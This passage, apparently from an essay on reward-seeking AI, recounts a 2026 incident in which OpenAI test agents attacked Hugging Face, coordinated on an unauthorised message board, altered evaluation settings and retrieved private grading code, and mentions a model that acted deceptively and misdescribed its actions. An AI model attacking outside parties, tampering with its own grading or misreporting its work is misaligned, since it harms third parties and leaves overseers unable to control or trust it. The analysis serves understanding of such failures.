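Unlike a paperclip maximiser, a reward-seeker has a target that changes with the grader. Under a good grader it may behave very well, as the later o3 did when it expected a reward for honesty. The danger comes when the grader is flawed or absent, or when the model finds a way to influence the grading.

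### The break-in at Hugging Face

In a similar case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and had not agreed to be a target. *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) attributes the break-in to two test models, but more than two agents may have been involved, since many copies of a model can run at once.

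In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers.

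On 19 July five agents built on other agents' work and went further. They ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code, according to the company's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026).

The instruction explains part of this. OpenAI had asked the agents to show how well they could hack, and any agent that wants a high score benefits from knowing how the scoring works, even if it has no special desire for approval. But nobody had told the agents to attack an outside company, and they could have attempted the tasks without knowing how OpenAI marked them. Their interest in the scoring fits the reward-seekers that Højmark and colleagues describe, but the link is a guess because those experiments used earlier models.

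Hugging Face suffered the intrusion as a side effect of someone else's test. Changing the evaluation's settings was closer to reward hacking, and it misled OpenAI. About 500 of the agents on the message board did not join the attack, but we can't count that as restraint without knowing why. Some may have objected to it, and others may have been busy or less capable.

Yudkowsky expected in 2001 that failures would appear early, in the laboratory. This one began in a laboratory but did not stay there, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Cross reported that the company cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September after internal tests in which the model acted deceptively, acted without permission and inaccurately described what it had done.

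California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, *Los Angeles Times*, November 2026). On this account, the company that ran the test is responsible, whatever the agents were trying to achieve.
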